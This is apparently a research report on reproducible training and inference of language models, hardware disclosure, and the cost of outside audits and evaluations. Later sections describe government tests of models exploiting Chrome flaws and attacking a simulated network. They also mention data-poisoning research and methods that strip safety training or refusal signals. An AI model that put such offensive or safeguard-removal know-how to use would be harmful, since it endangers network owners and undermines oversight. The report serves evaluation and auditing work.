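| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 0.25% of steps rerun on suspicion, 6% of those reruns confirmed | One step in 6,700 |

The developers counted different things and could count only the errors they noticed. At ByteDance's rate, 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, which is close to Google's estimate. A run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, which took 2.8 million GPU hours, might have about one incident.

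Such faults are hard to find because they come and go. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. Zheng and colleagues describe ten runs started from the same saved copy of a model on the same cluster. The loss jumped sharply in six of them, at different points, before engineers concluded that the hardware was the cause. Only a quarter of the defects in that study showed up before the GPUs went into service, and 40% appeared after about a year.

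They also report that standard stress tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs, while Lei and colleagues say Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches about 70%. The teams may have used different tests or different sets of faulty chips, but both conclude that testing GPUs before a run isn't enough.

Most errors do little visible harm. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the worst machine changed the gradient by about 5% in a single step. But one of their fine-tuned models scored zero on CosmosQA because its loss jumped near the end of training, too late for the model to recover. Models trained on the same machine for other tasks performed normally.

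A training run can be damaged even if its loss stays steady. Xia and colleagues deliberately corrupted different parts of the computation. Errors in the numbers that determine how strongly each token attends to earlier ones barely affected the loss at first, but they caused the largest differences by the end. Most other errors in the model's forward calculations caused bigger jumps in the loss, which then faded. The researchers corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time, so their results show which parts are vulnerable but don't measure how much damage a typical fault does.

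Silent errors make it harder to interpret a failed attempt to repeat a run, because either machine could be at fault. If the software is deterministic, engineers can rerun a suspicious step on a second machine of the same type, and any difference points to a hardware error. Without deterministic software, they can't easily tell a hardware error from ordinary variation.

### What outsiders can use instead

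Repeating a frontier run costs too much for almost anyone outside the largest companies. Repeating the 54 days of Llama 3 405B's training described above would cost about $42 million at $2 per GPU hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for its own costs. The full run would cost more. Even a developer has little reason to pay for a second copy of a model it already has. Outsiders therefore have to rely on records, checkpoints and smaller models they can train themselves.

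Records of a training run's chips, software, number formats and interruptions help an auditor work out why two results differ. The auditor can also use them to check roughly whether the stated hardware could have done the stated amount of computation in the time reported. The records can't prove that the developer's account is true, and many developers publish very little. Ríos and colleagues want every model's release documents to name the hardware used for both training and inference.

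A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. With a series of checkpoints, an auditor can test when a dangerous ability appeared or whether safety training removed it. An auditor who also has the code, the data and the optimiser's running averages can rerun the training between two checkpoints and compare the result with the developer's. Some proposed proofs that a claimed training run took place use the same method. Short stretches work best because the weights have less time to diverge from the developer's. On matching hardware with deterministic software, the result should be identical, while on other hardware the auditor has to decide how much difference to accept. Rerunning a thousandth of the training takes a thousandth of the computation but as much memory as the full run.

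Fully open models come with their training data and code as well as their weights, and often with checkpoints. Examples include OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Outsiders can retrain a small model of this kind from scratch, changing only the chip or number format.

Nelaturu and colleagues' study still lacks a language-model version, but one would be affordable with a model of one billion weights. Training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token, so training this model on 20 billion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would finish in about 84 hours, for roughly $170. Twenty runs, with five seeds on each of four types of chip, would cost a few thousand dollars if the other chips were similarly priced.

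Such a study could test general claims about hardware, but it could not show how a particular frontier model would have turned out on other chips. Some problems may also appear only at larger scale. Ma and colleagues saw no sudden jumps in loss during pre-training, even on defective machines, and suggest that their model may have been too small or their runs too short.

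## What makes results reproducible across machines, and what does it cost?

Repeating a model's answers is far cheaper than repeating its training, and engineers can do it in several ways. The weakest method makes rounding errors so small that they rarely change a token. Stronger methods fix the order in which a chip adds numbers, so that chips of the same type make the same errors every time. The strongest method so far does this for most of a model's arithmetic across three types of Nvidia GPU.

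### Higher precision

The simplest remedy is to run the model in FP32. Yuan and colleagues say this doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16, so they developed LayerCast, which keeps the weights in BF16 and makes a temporary FP32 copy of each matrix just before the chip multiplies by it. All the arithmetic is then in FP32, but the model needs 34% less memory than with FP32 weights.

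LayerCast saves more memory than time. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that the chip still has to read the FP32 copies, at four bytes per weight, and reading weights usually limits generation speed.

Neither method guarantees identical answers. With LayerCast, up to 3.4% of answers still diverged in Yuan and colleagues' tests. Plain FP32 did much worse on long tasks. According to their appendix, 24% of the hard programming problems produced diverging answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, compared with 100% in BF16. (The appendix also gives 5.8% for MATH500 in FP32, where the main text has 2.2%.)

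Cooper and colleagues explain why more precision can't solve the problem completely. A token changes when rounding shifts the gap between the two highest scores by more than the gap itself. They measured this gap at 2.6 million positions in the answers of three small models. It was below 0.1 at about 1% of positions and below 0.001 at about one in 10,000. The number of vulnerable tokens is therefore roughly proportional to the size of the rounding error. Making the error ten times smaller means a tenth as many changed tokens, but never none. For small shifts, approximately:

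- probability that a token changes = ½ × *k* × shift in the gap

Here *k* is between 0.06 and 0.17, depending on the model. The half is there because rounding is as likely to widen the gap as to narrow it. The following estimates take *k* as 0.1 and use the median shifts that Cooper and colleagues measured between GPUs.

| Method | Median shift | Tokens changed | 500-token answers that diverge | 10,000-token answers that diverge |
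|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.063 | 0.3% | 79% | Almost all |
| LayerCast | 0.000036 | 0.0002% | 0.1% | 2% |

Cooper and colleagues compared answers from an A100, an L40S and an H100 on four benchmarks. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of the problems produced different text on at least two of the GPUs, compared with at most 0.51% with LayerCast.

### Fixing the order of additions on one type of chip

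Batch-invariant kernels removed all the variation from Thinking Machines Lab's Feynman test. They run more slowly because they can't split long sums among idle cores when a batch is small.

The usual estimate of a 20% slowdown comes from Thinking Machines Lab, which gave that figure for matrix multiplication alone. When it tested a whole system, a job that took 26 seconds with standard vLLM took 42 seconds with the new kernels designed for reproducibility, 61.5% longer. Later the same month, LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to 34% in SGLang, running an 8-billion-parameter model on one H200. It attributed most of the remaining slowdown to unoptimised kernels and hoped to get below 20%.

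In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) independently tested SGLang's deterministic mode and found that it produced 24 to 36% fewer tokens per second. This agrees with LMSYS's result, since a job that takes 34% longer produces about 26% fewer tokens per second. The slowdown can be worse when requests are mixed, because SGLang applies the mode to the whole batch even if only one user wants repeatable output. In Gond, Kamath and colleagues' test, the server produced 931 tokens per second with 11 ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of the 11 required deterministic output.

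In one of LMSYS's tests of SGLang, 50 trials gave up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. Deterministic mode also works at temperatures above zero, because each request can have its own random seed. At launch it covered only dense models, and splitting a model over more than two chips by tensor parallelism could still change the results. It can make results repeatable on AMD's GPUs as well as Nvidia's, but it doesn't make results from the two match, because they round differently.

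According to Cankaya, DeepSeek has since described deterministic, batch-invariant kernels for a large mixture-of-experts model in its technical report on DeepSeek-V4. The company claims that they add minimal overhead, with a negligible amount for token generation. If this is right, much of the slowdown in SGLang came from immature kernels and not from batch invariance itself. However, DeepSeek had the resources to write kernels for its own model, and Gond and colleagues doubt that most operators could keep doing this for every new model and chip.

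Their alternative, LLM-42, leaves the fast kernels alone and checks their output:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens in the ordinary way, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. It recalculates those tokens in a single pass that always has the same size, so the kernels always group the additions in the same way.
3. If the tokens match, the server sends them to the user. If one differs, it keeps the tokens before the mismatch, takes the next token from the checking pass, and generates the rest again.
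4. In both cases, it replaces the KV cache entries with those from the checking pass, so that small rounding differences can't affect later tokens.

The check takes little time because the chip processes many tokens each time it reads the weights. Most tokens pass, and with windows of 32 tokens, more than half of the requests needed no correction. Longer windows make each check more efficient but waste more work after a mismatch, so LLM-42 checks short windows from several requests together.

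When one request in 11 needed deterministic output, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, 2% below the normal speed. When every request needed it, LLM-42 regenerated at most 11% of tokens and was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other. Gond and colleagues ran all these tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and H100s, so the slowdown for larger models is uncertain. Like batch-invariant kernels, LLM-42 guarantees the same output only on the same type of GPU.

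Operators can also avoid the slowdown by recording how they ran the model. If an operator logs the batch size at each step and the other conditions in Cankaya's list, someone with the same type of chip can recreate those conditions and get identical results. However, that person depends on the operator's records.

### The same arithmetic on different chips

Cooper and colleagues' own system, ReproFuse, appeared in September 2026. It aims to make different GPUs perform exactly the same additions in the same order. It replaces the kernels for a model's linear layers, the multiplications by its weight matrices that make up most of the arithmetic, and follows four rules:

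- The chip calculates in FP32 on its general-purpose cores, where IEEE 754 fixes the result of every operation. It never uses tensor cores.
- Every GPU uses the same kernel settings. Ordinary software often tries many settings and keeps the fastest, but when the researchers ran the same search on three GPUs, all three agreed for only three of nine matrix shapes.
- The length of a sum alone determines how many parts it is split into, and the chip always adds the parts in the same order.
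- The batch size has no effect on the grouping, for batches of up to 64 requests.

ReproFuse also reads the weights in BF16 and converts them inside the chip, so it has half the memory traffic of LayerCast. It ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast in 36 comparisons. Without tensor cores, its multiplications took a median of 2.4 times as long as those in ordinary inference during generation and 5.6 times as long during prompt processing. An H100 also loses much of its advantage when its tensor cores aren't used. For one small model, the cheaper L40S ran four of the five types of layer at least as fast as the H100.

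In tests on the A100, L40S and H100, the outputs of the linear layers were bit-for-bit identical. Whole answers also matched for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the twelfth, one of 1,319 GSM8K problems produced different text but the same final answer. The researchers traced this to attention, which ReproFuse leaves to the standard kernels. ReproFuse therefore guarantees identical results for most of the arithmetic but not for the complete model. The researchers tested answers only from models with 3 to 8 billion weights, each on a single GPU.

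The following table shows how far each remedy extends.

| Remedy | Same output at any batch size | Same output on different Nvidia GPUs | Same output on other makers' chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 or LayerCast | Usually | Usually | Untested |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4's kernels | Yes, according to DeepSeek | Not reported | Not reported |
| LLM-42 | Yes, for requests that ask for it | No | No |
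| ReproFuse | Yes, for batches of up to 64 requests | Yes for linear layers, nearly always for whole answers | Untested |

None of this research shows a large model giving bitwise identical answers on chips from two manufacturers. In principle, ReproFuse's method should work on any chip that follows IEEE 754, but Cooper and colleagues call this an open problem, because the software differs as well as the hardware. Khattak and colleagues' work on AMD's chips suggests that any solution will have to avoid matrix units, as ReproFuse does, and will run more slowly as a result. An auditor comparing an Nvidia system with a Google or Huawei one should therefore expect some differences in wording and design the test to allow for them.

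### Exact repetition or repeated sampling

Researchers disagree about whether evaluations need bit-for-bit identical output. Gond and colleagues list evaluation runs and safety audits among the tasks that do. Yuan and colleagues recommend asking each question many times at a temperature above zero, then reporting the average score, the average answer length and error bars. They recommend FP32 for people who rely on a single run at temperature zero.

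The two methods serve different purposes. Exact repetition is best for checking whether two computations are the same. An engineer who updates a server can rerun old prompts and know that any change in the output comes from the update. An auditor who finds one dangerous answer can replay it and show that the model really produced it. Cankaya makes a similar argument about checking a developer's claims. If auditors have to excuse small mismatches as noise, a dishonest operator can hide unreported changes to the software or extra work among them. (For this purpose, batch-invariant kernels have a drawback, because an auditor can't use the output to check whether the operator reported the batch size correctly.)

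A repeatable score can still be misleading. In Yuan and colleagues' FP32 runs on A100s, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got the same AIME'24 score every time at temperature zero, but that score was about 11 points below the model's average over many sampled answers. Batch-invariant kernels could make a BF16 score just as repeatable without making it a better estimate of the model's ability.

Repeated sampling is the better way to estimate how often a model solves a problem or refuses a request, so Gond and colleagues' claim that evaluations need identical output is too broad. Sampling also works on a hosted service, where the tester can't choose the kernels. Generating 64 answers per question takes about 64 times as much computation as generating one, but the extra answers reduce the effect of rounding. With 64 answers per question, this model's AIME'24 average varied slightly more between set-ups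 in FP32 (0.74 points) than in BF16 (0.37), so random variation from sampling probably mattered more than the number format.

Exact repetition only partly helps a tester compare two versions of a model. It removes the effect of batch size, but the new weights also shift the scores of nearly tied tokens, so some answers will change for reasons unrelated to ability. The tester still has to compare the results question by question and check whether the changes favour one version.

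A safety audit may need both repeated sampling, to measure how often a model misbehaves, and exact replay, to investigate particular cases. LLM-42 would suit this well because it has a setting that makes individual requests deterministic. A company could turn it on for an auditor's requests with almost no effect on other customers' service.

### What developers disclose about their hardware

A tester can't recreate a set-up that nobody described. In their June 2026 survey of about 4,000 popular Hugging Face models, Ríos and colleagues could find no sign of which chips were used to train more than 40% of the models. They found signs of Nvidia chips for another 41%, and signs of only other makers' chips for less than a fifth.

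These figures depend on an automatic classifier, which can miss chips. Its list omits chips from Cerebras and SambaNova, for example, although Cerebras trained a family of models on its own hardware. It can also count inference hardware as training hardware, because the list includes OpenVINO, Intel's software for running trained models, and Inferentia, an Amazon chip designed for inference. The survey gives no error rate, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the classifier would have to be wrong about hundreds of models to change the overall result.

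Ríos and colleagues say that disclosure is just as poor for inference hardware, though they don't provide a count. This gap matters more to someone reading a benchmark score, because inference hardware is what the test ran on. The software matters too, and Pape and colleagues could confirm a list of required software for only 43% of the relevant papers.

The survey also cites an Epoch AI test in which GLM-4.6, an open-weight model, scored from roughly 0% to 85% on GPQA Diamond depending on which company hosted it. Ríos and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in each company's set-up, including its hardware. But GPQA questions have four answer options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Numerical rounding can't explain a score near zero, which suggests that the service was failing to return usable answers. A report that named only the chip would not help readers discover this.

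### What an evaluation report should state

Differences in the exact prompt are especially easy to overlook. The template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, and Cooper and colleagues found that when a series of tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of problems seemed to get different answers on different GPUs for this reason alone.

It also matters whether an FP32 run really used FP32. Many Nvidia GPUs can speed up FP32 multiplication by rounding the inputs to a shorter format called TF32. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, this made the errors about 160 times as large. Turning TF32 off in PyTorch, a standard AI library, had no effect on kernels written in the programming language Triton, which have their own setting.

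This list gives the conditions Cankaya found necessary for exact repetition and the details a reader needs to interpret a score. The entries on the right describe an imaginary test.

| Item | Example of what to write |
|---|---|
| Model | Name, release date and checksum of the weights file |
| Chip type and count | Two Nvidia H100 PCIe GPUs with 80 GB each |
| Number format | BF16 for weights, arithmetic and KV cache; no quantization |
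| Engine and version | vLLM 0.11.2, PyTorch 2.9, CUDA 12.8; name of the attention kernel; no custom kernels |
| Parallelism | Tensor parallelism over two GPUs, for both prefill and generation |
| Batch setting | At most 32 requests at once; standard kernels; log of the batch size at each step available |
| Prompt | Full text sent to the model, including the system prompt and any date |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7; limit of 32,768 tokens; no repetition penalty; list of random seeds |
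| Repeated runs | 16 answers per question; average score, margin of error and results for each question |

People who test a model through a hosted service can't fill in most of the hardware and software entries. They should give the name of the service, the model version it advertised and the dates of the test, and write "not disclosed" for anything the provider would not tell them.

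## Who has the hardware to test the largest models?

Running a private copy of one of the largest open-weight models of 2026 takes at least one or two servers, each with eight high-end accelerators. The leading developers and some government institutes have access to such machines, and other testers can rent them. Testing what a model can do as an autonomous agent costs more than loading it, and can take days of computing time and thousands of dollars.

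### How many accelerators a model needs

The minimum follows from the size of the weights:

- memory for the weights = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8
- accelerators needed = memory for the weights ÷ memory per accelerator, rounded up

A model with 1.6 trillion weights takes up 1.6 TB of memory at eight bits per weight. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 GB, so the weights need at least twelve H200s. Servers usually hold eight, so a tester needs two servers. At four bits, the weights take up 800 GB and fit on six H200s in one server.

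*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token. NVIDIA (2026) counts 1.65 trillion in a version from August. Most of the weights are in the experts that the model chooses between, which DeepSeek stores in FP4. It uses larger formats for the rest. The model therefore needs much closer to 800 GB of memory than to the 1.6 TB it would need with 8-bit weights.

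Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is larger still. *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion weights, with 104 billion of them used for each token. At four bits each, the weights would take 1.4 TB, but the published files take 1.56 TB because the 4-bit format also stores scaling factors and some weights are in larger formats. These files alone would fill more than eleven H200s. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a similar overhead, it takes about 0.9 TB and still fits in one H200 server.

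A working system also needs memory for the KV cache and other data. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) says that K3 barely fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the smaller B200s. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* lists 32 H200s for a single copy. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out GPUs, quotes Moonshot's recommendation of 64 or more accelerators. Larger setups leave more memory for long texts and many simultaneous users, which a tester may not need.

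One user reported on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page that K3 ran on 16 H200s in two servers. The weights took about 103 GB of each chip's memory, and the KV cache had room for 308,608 tokens in total. K3 can accept more than a million tokens in one request, so this set-up could hold less than a third of the longest request. Ten agents sharing the cache equally would each get about 31,000 tokens, which is very little for long tasks.

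The same user had first tried to run K3 with vLLM on the same kind of chip and failed. The weights took up 130 GB per chip, apparently because vLLM was copying part of the model onto every chip, and this left too little room for the cache. Doubling the number of chips reduced the weights' memory use by only 3 GB per chip. The two servers had enough memory, but K3 ran on them only after the user switched to SGLang.

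The age of the chips also affects speed. H200s can't do 4-bit arithmetic directly, so the software has to convert the weights to a larger format as it uses them. The user got 16.8 tokens per second for a single request. The vLLM team reports 118 on 16 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, seven times as fast, before adding a technique that roughly tripled that speed.

### The cost of renting the machines

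Rental prices vary with the chip, the supplier and the length of the contract. The table below uses an assumed range of $2 to $4 per accelerator per hour. The lower figure is the rent DeepSeek assumed for its H800s in 2024, and newer chips may well cost more.

| Accelerators | Cost per hour | Cost per week |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $16–32 | $2,700–5,400 |
| 16 | $32–64 | $5,400–10,800 |
| 32 | $64–128 | $10,800–21,500 |
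| 64 | $128–256 | $21,500–43,000 |

A university group could afford a week on 16 chips, though perhaps not for every new model. But small-scale hosting is inefficient. With 54 requests running at once, the user's 16 H200s generated 147 tokens per second, or about 530,000 an hour. At $32 an hour, that comes to $60 per million tokens. *Kimi K3*, from Thunder Compute, another GPU rental company, lists the price on Moonshot's own service as $15 per million generated tokens plus $3 per million input tokens.

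The user's system had not reached its maximum speed, so larger batches would narrow the gap. But a commercial service can fill its batches with requests from thousands of customers, while a single tester pays for idle time. Running a private copy makes sense when the tester needs control over the model, but not to save money.

### Two government tests of Chinese models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) chose to run its own copy of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the set-up:

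1. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud-based servers, with H200, B200 and B300 chips. It sent nothing to Z.ai's service or to any other company that hosts the model.
2. It used the FP8 version instead of the 16-bit one, because Z.ai itself seemed to serve FP8 to customers.
3. It followed Z.ai's recommendations for settings such as temperature, context length and the amount of reasoning.
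4. It reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, to rule out errors in the set-up and check that FP8 had not significantly damaged the model.

The last step is a cheap way to catch the kinds of faults that lowered scores on some hosted services. Testers can also easily get a setting wrong. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

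The check could still miss a small loss of accuracy, because CAISI's GPQA score of 91.4% has a standard error of 2 points. Short science and mathematics questions also don't show whether the model works properly as an agent over hundreds of steps. CAISI doesn't give separate results for the three types of chip, so readers can't tell whether the results differed between them.

Having its own copy of GLM-5.2 let CAISI test the model on software engineering, science, mathematics and cyberattacks, and measure how well it refused dangerous requests and resisted attempts to hijack it. CAISI warns that Z.ai's service might give different results, especially on safeguards, because a hosting company can add its own filters. The results therefore apply to the model that anyone can download, which is the version most relevant to misuse by someone with their own machines.

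CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3 much more narrowly. Moonshot opened K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They say they ran only a selection of cyber tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup".

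One of these tests was ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's earlier report gives GLM-5.2 21.4% on the same benchmark, and neither document explains the difference. K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target machine. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

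In the other test, The Last Ones, the model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institutes gave K3 ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of the ten attempts.

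These results cover only cyber skills. The institutes based K3's overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone, so that rating is less certain than those of other models. They published nothing about K3's knowledge of biology or its resistance to hijacking, although it outperformed GLM-5.2 on both cyber tests. CAISI had tested even Kimi K2 Thinking, an older and smaller model, more broadly, examining its software, science, mathematics and cyber skills and measuring how far it censored its answers.

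There isn't enough evidence to blame this on a shortage of chips. The institutes don't say what was unusual about the hosting. The weights were not yet public, so the institutes may have depended on someone else's copy, and they may not have wanted to send confidential tests to it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* says that AISI planned to run its usual tests once it could download the weights, which suggests that access was at least part of the problem.

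### Why testing costs more than loading

Loading K3 on the 16 H200s took 13 minutes, which costs about $7 at $32 an hour. Ten attempts at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens each, can use a billion tokens. Most of these are likely to be text that the agent rereads at each step, which is quick to process. If 1% are newly generated, producing those 10 million tokens at the speeds the user measured for 8 to 16 simultaneous requests would take 36 to 63 hours and cost roughly $1,200 to $2,000.

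A hosted service is usually cheaper. AISI estimated the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at the developers' advertised prices.

| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | $850 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $460 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $1.19 | $12 |

AISI did not actually use the developers' services for the two open-weight models, so its own costs may have been different.

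Ten attempts also leave a lot of uncertainty, because one success is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. A tester would need about 140 attempts to measure a rate of 10% to within 5 percentage points. For a single exercise, that could take 14 billion tokens and would cost about $12,000 at the Opus price.

Cutting the token limit saves money but can make a model look less capable than it is. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests, run with the AI security company Irregular, that gave models much higher token limits than usual. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so steady improvement takes exponentially more computation.

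AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt at the 50-million-token limit, and never more than $60. It has 96 tasks of this kind, so ten attempts at each would cost about $10,000 per model. AISI's early results, which covered only cyber tasks, showed that fixed budgets can understate ability, and it found the same in later tests that included software engineering, mathematics and healthcare. A tester with little money may therefore underestimate a dangerous skill as well as measure it imprecisely.

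Researchers who test agents on other tasks report similar costs. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) uses data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of AI agents. *EarlyEval* (2026) collects costs for software engineering tests, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) compiles figures from several projects.

| Evaluation | Published cost |
|---|---|
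| One agent on eight HAL benchmarks | About $800 (median) |
| One pass through SWE-bench Multimodal | More than $2,200 for the most expensive model |
| One run of a frontier model on GAIA, a test for AI assistants | Up to $2,829 before savings from caching |
| 21,730 attempts by agents using nine models, on nine benchmarks | About $40,000 |

The cost of an evaluation also depends on the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions and manages its steps. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a $22,000 comparison of agent set-ups in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold. Testers therefore can't estimate an evaluation's cost from the model's price per token alone.

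Better test design can reduce these costs. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recommends successive halving, in which the tester tries many agents on a few tasks, drops the weakest and tests the rest further. On SWE-bench, this met the paper's target for choosing a good agent at 6.6% of the cost of a full evaluation. AISI has released optstop, a free tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough.

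These methods help less with rare failures. If an agent does something dangerous in one attempt out of 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At $10 each, that would cost $30,000. Successive halving can't avoid this cost, because it saves money by giving up early on agents that look unpromising, and a short trial is likely to miss a rare failure.

### What different testers can run

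The following table is a rough comparison. It assumes a model of K3's size when it refers to open weights.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Closed model | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | On its own or rented machines | Full access to its own models | Time before release |
| AISI or CAISI | On public or rented machines | Through a service, sometimes with filters off | Developers' permission |
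| Non-profit evaluator | On rented machines, for short periods | Through a service, often with usage limits | Staff, money and time |
| University group | On rented machines or with a public grant | Usually the ordinary public service | Money and competition for grants |
| Small-country regulator | On rented machines | The ordinary public service, unless it can negotiate more | Specialist staff and bargaining power |

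AISI probably has the best publicly documented hardware of any outside tester. In a policy paper, the UK government promises it dedicated access to public computing power. The main machine is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,444 H100 GPUs according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* (2025). Even at 80 GB per GPU, 1% of the machine would have more than twice the memory that K3's weights need.

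AISI shares Isambard-AI with many other users, though. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* mentions that AISI used the supercomputer for a joint study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. The government also awards time to start-ups, and the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* gives a maximum of 1 million GPU hours each. That is enough to run 16 GPUs for seven years, so a similar grant to an auditor would allow a lot of testing.

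Britain plans to expand its public AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, puts the investment in public computing at up to £2 billion, including a new supercomputer in Edinburgh. The second existing machine, Dawn in Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel GPUs. To use it, an auditor would need serving software that supports both Intel's chips and the model being tested.

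Outside researchers can apply for time on both machines, but the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* requires projects to take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. A regulator in another country would therefore need to work with a British partner.

Other governments have similar schemes. The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, gives researchers time on machines that public agencies and companies provide. The European Union's public supercomputers include JUPITER in Germany, which has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. These schemes generally award time to projects that apply in advance, which suits research better than urgent tests of newly released models.

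Researchers who want to study a model's internal activations can also use the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service led by Northeastern University in Boston. It runs open-weight models on shared machines and lets researchers read and change the activations remotely, so they don't need their own accelerators. However, they depend on the service to host the model they want to study.

Non-profit evaluators have fewer resources. METR, an American organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity can delay its measurements or make it skip a model. That capacity presumably includes staff as well as computing power.

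Before a model's release, the developer decides how much testing outsiders can do. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside researchers often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage, and sometimes have only days to finish. They can't speed up the tests by adding accelerators of their own, because the model runs on the developer's machines.

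Regulators in small countries could rent the same servers as everyone else, since a week on 16 H200s costs less than many official studies. Hiring people who can get a new model running in a week is harder, as the failed attempt with vLLM suggests. For closed models, a small country may also have little bargaining power with the developer. CAISI tested three American models with their external filters switched off, which a regulator with only an ordinary customer account could not do.

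### Smaller models, hosted services and donated credits

Some testers can do useful work without large machines. Small models are good for developing a test, finding faults in its scoring and studying how training affects behaviour. A researcher can repeat such an experiment many times for the cost of one run on K3. But tests on a small model can't show what a larger one can do, so anyone who wants to know whether K3 has a dangerous skill has to test K3 itself. K3 completed an attack on a whole simulated network, while GLM-5.2, also a very large model, stalled at step 11 on average.

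Hosted services make testing the largest models affordable and are often the sensible choice. At the developers' prices, ten attempts at The Last Ones with DeepSeek-V4-Pro would cost $12, which is less than renting an eight-chip server for an hour on the assumptions above. For a capability test with public questions, a tester gains little from running a private copy of the model beyond knowing exactly what ran.

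A private copy is more valuable when the questions are secret, when the exact number format matters, or when the tester wants to change the model. Retraining all of K3's weights to see how easily its safety training can be removed would take about 45 TB of memory under the 16-byte rule, or 318 H200s. Methods that change only some of the weights, or remove the internal signal behind refusals, may need little more memory than inference. CAISI warns that people who host GLM-5.2 themselves can use such methods, but it did not test a modified version. Its refusal results therefore show how easy the model is to misuse through prompts alone, which is the minimum risk.

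Donated credits can pay for testing, and could easily cover the roughly $46,000 that the 242 agent evaluations in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* cost. But credits for a developer's service don't give the tester the weights, and they don't necessarily raise the usage limits that Axios describes. They also make the tester dependent on a company it may need to criticise. Credits from a cloud provider with no stake in the model would avoid most of that conflict of interest, and the tester could use them to run an open-weight model privately.

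## How much do computing power and model access each add to an audit?

An auditor with enough money can rent accelerators from a cloud company, but not the weights of someone else's closed model. In November 2026, Goyal, Cen and Ho published an experiment that measures how far extra queries and computing power can make up for this limited access. They found that it depends on the purpose of the audit.

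### Three audits with different resources

Goyal and colleagues used a probe in place of a human auditor. The probe is a small neural network that receives information from the audited model and outputs a verdict. They varied how many of the model's internal layers the probe had access to (access), how many queries or transcripts it received (data) and how many weights it had (compute).

In one fairness audit, researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers to make yes-or-no predictions about members of two groups. For each classifier, a probe estimated the gap between the groups' average predictions. Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest probes. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

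This makes sense, because the gap is a property of the outputs. An auditor could even estimate it by simple counting. If the auditor splits *n* queries equally between the groups, and about half the predictions in each group are "yes", then:

- standard error of the gap ≈ 1 ÷ √*n*

The error falls from 10 percentage points with 100 queries to 1 point with 10,000. An auditor who can send 10,000 queries doesn't need a probe or access to the model's internals.

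In the manipulation audit, the probe has to detect when a developer cheats. For example, a bank's model might reject a loan applicant. When the auditor asks about that person, the bank instead returns the model's answer for a similar applicant whom the model approves.

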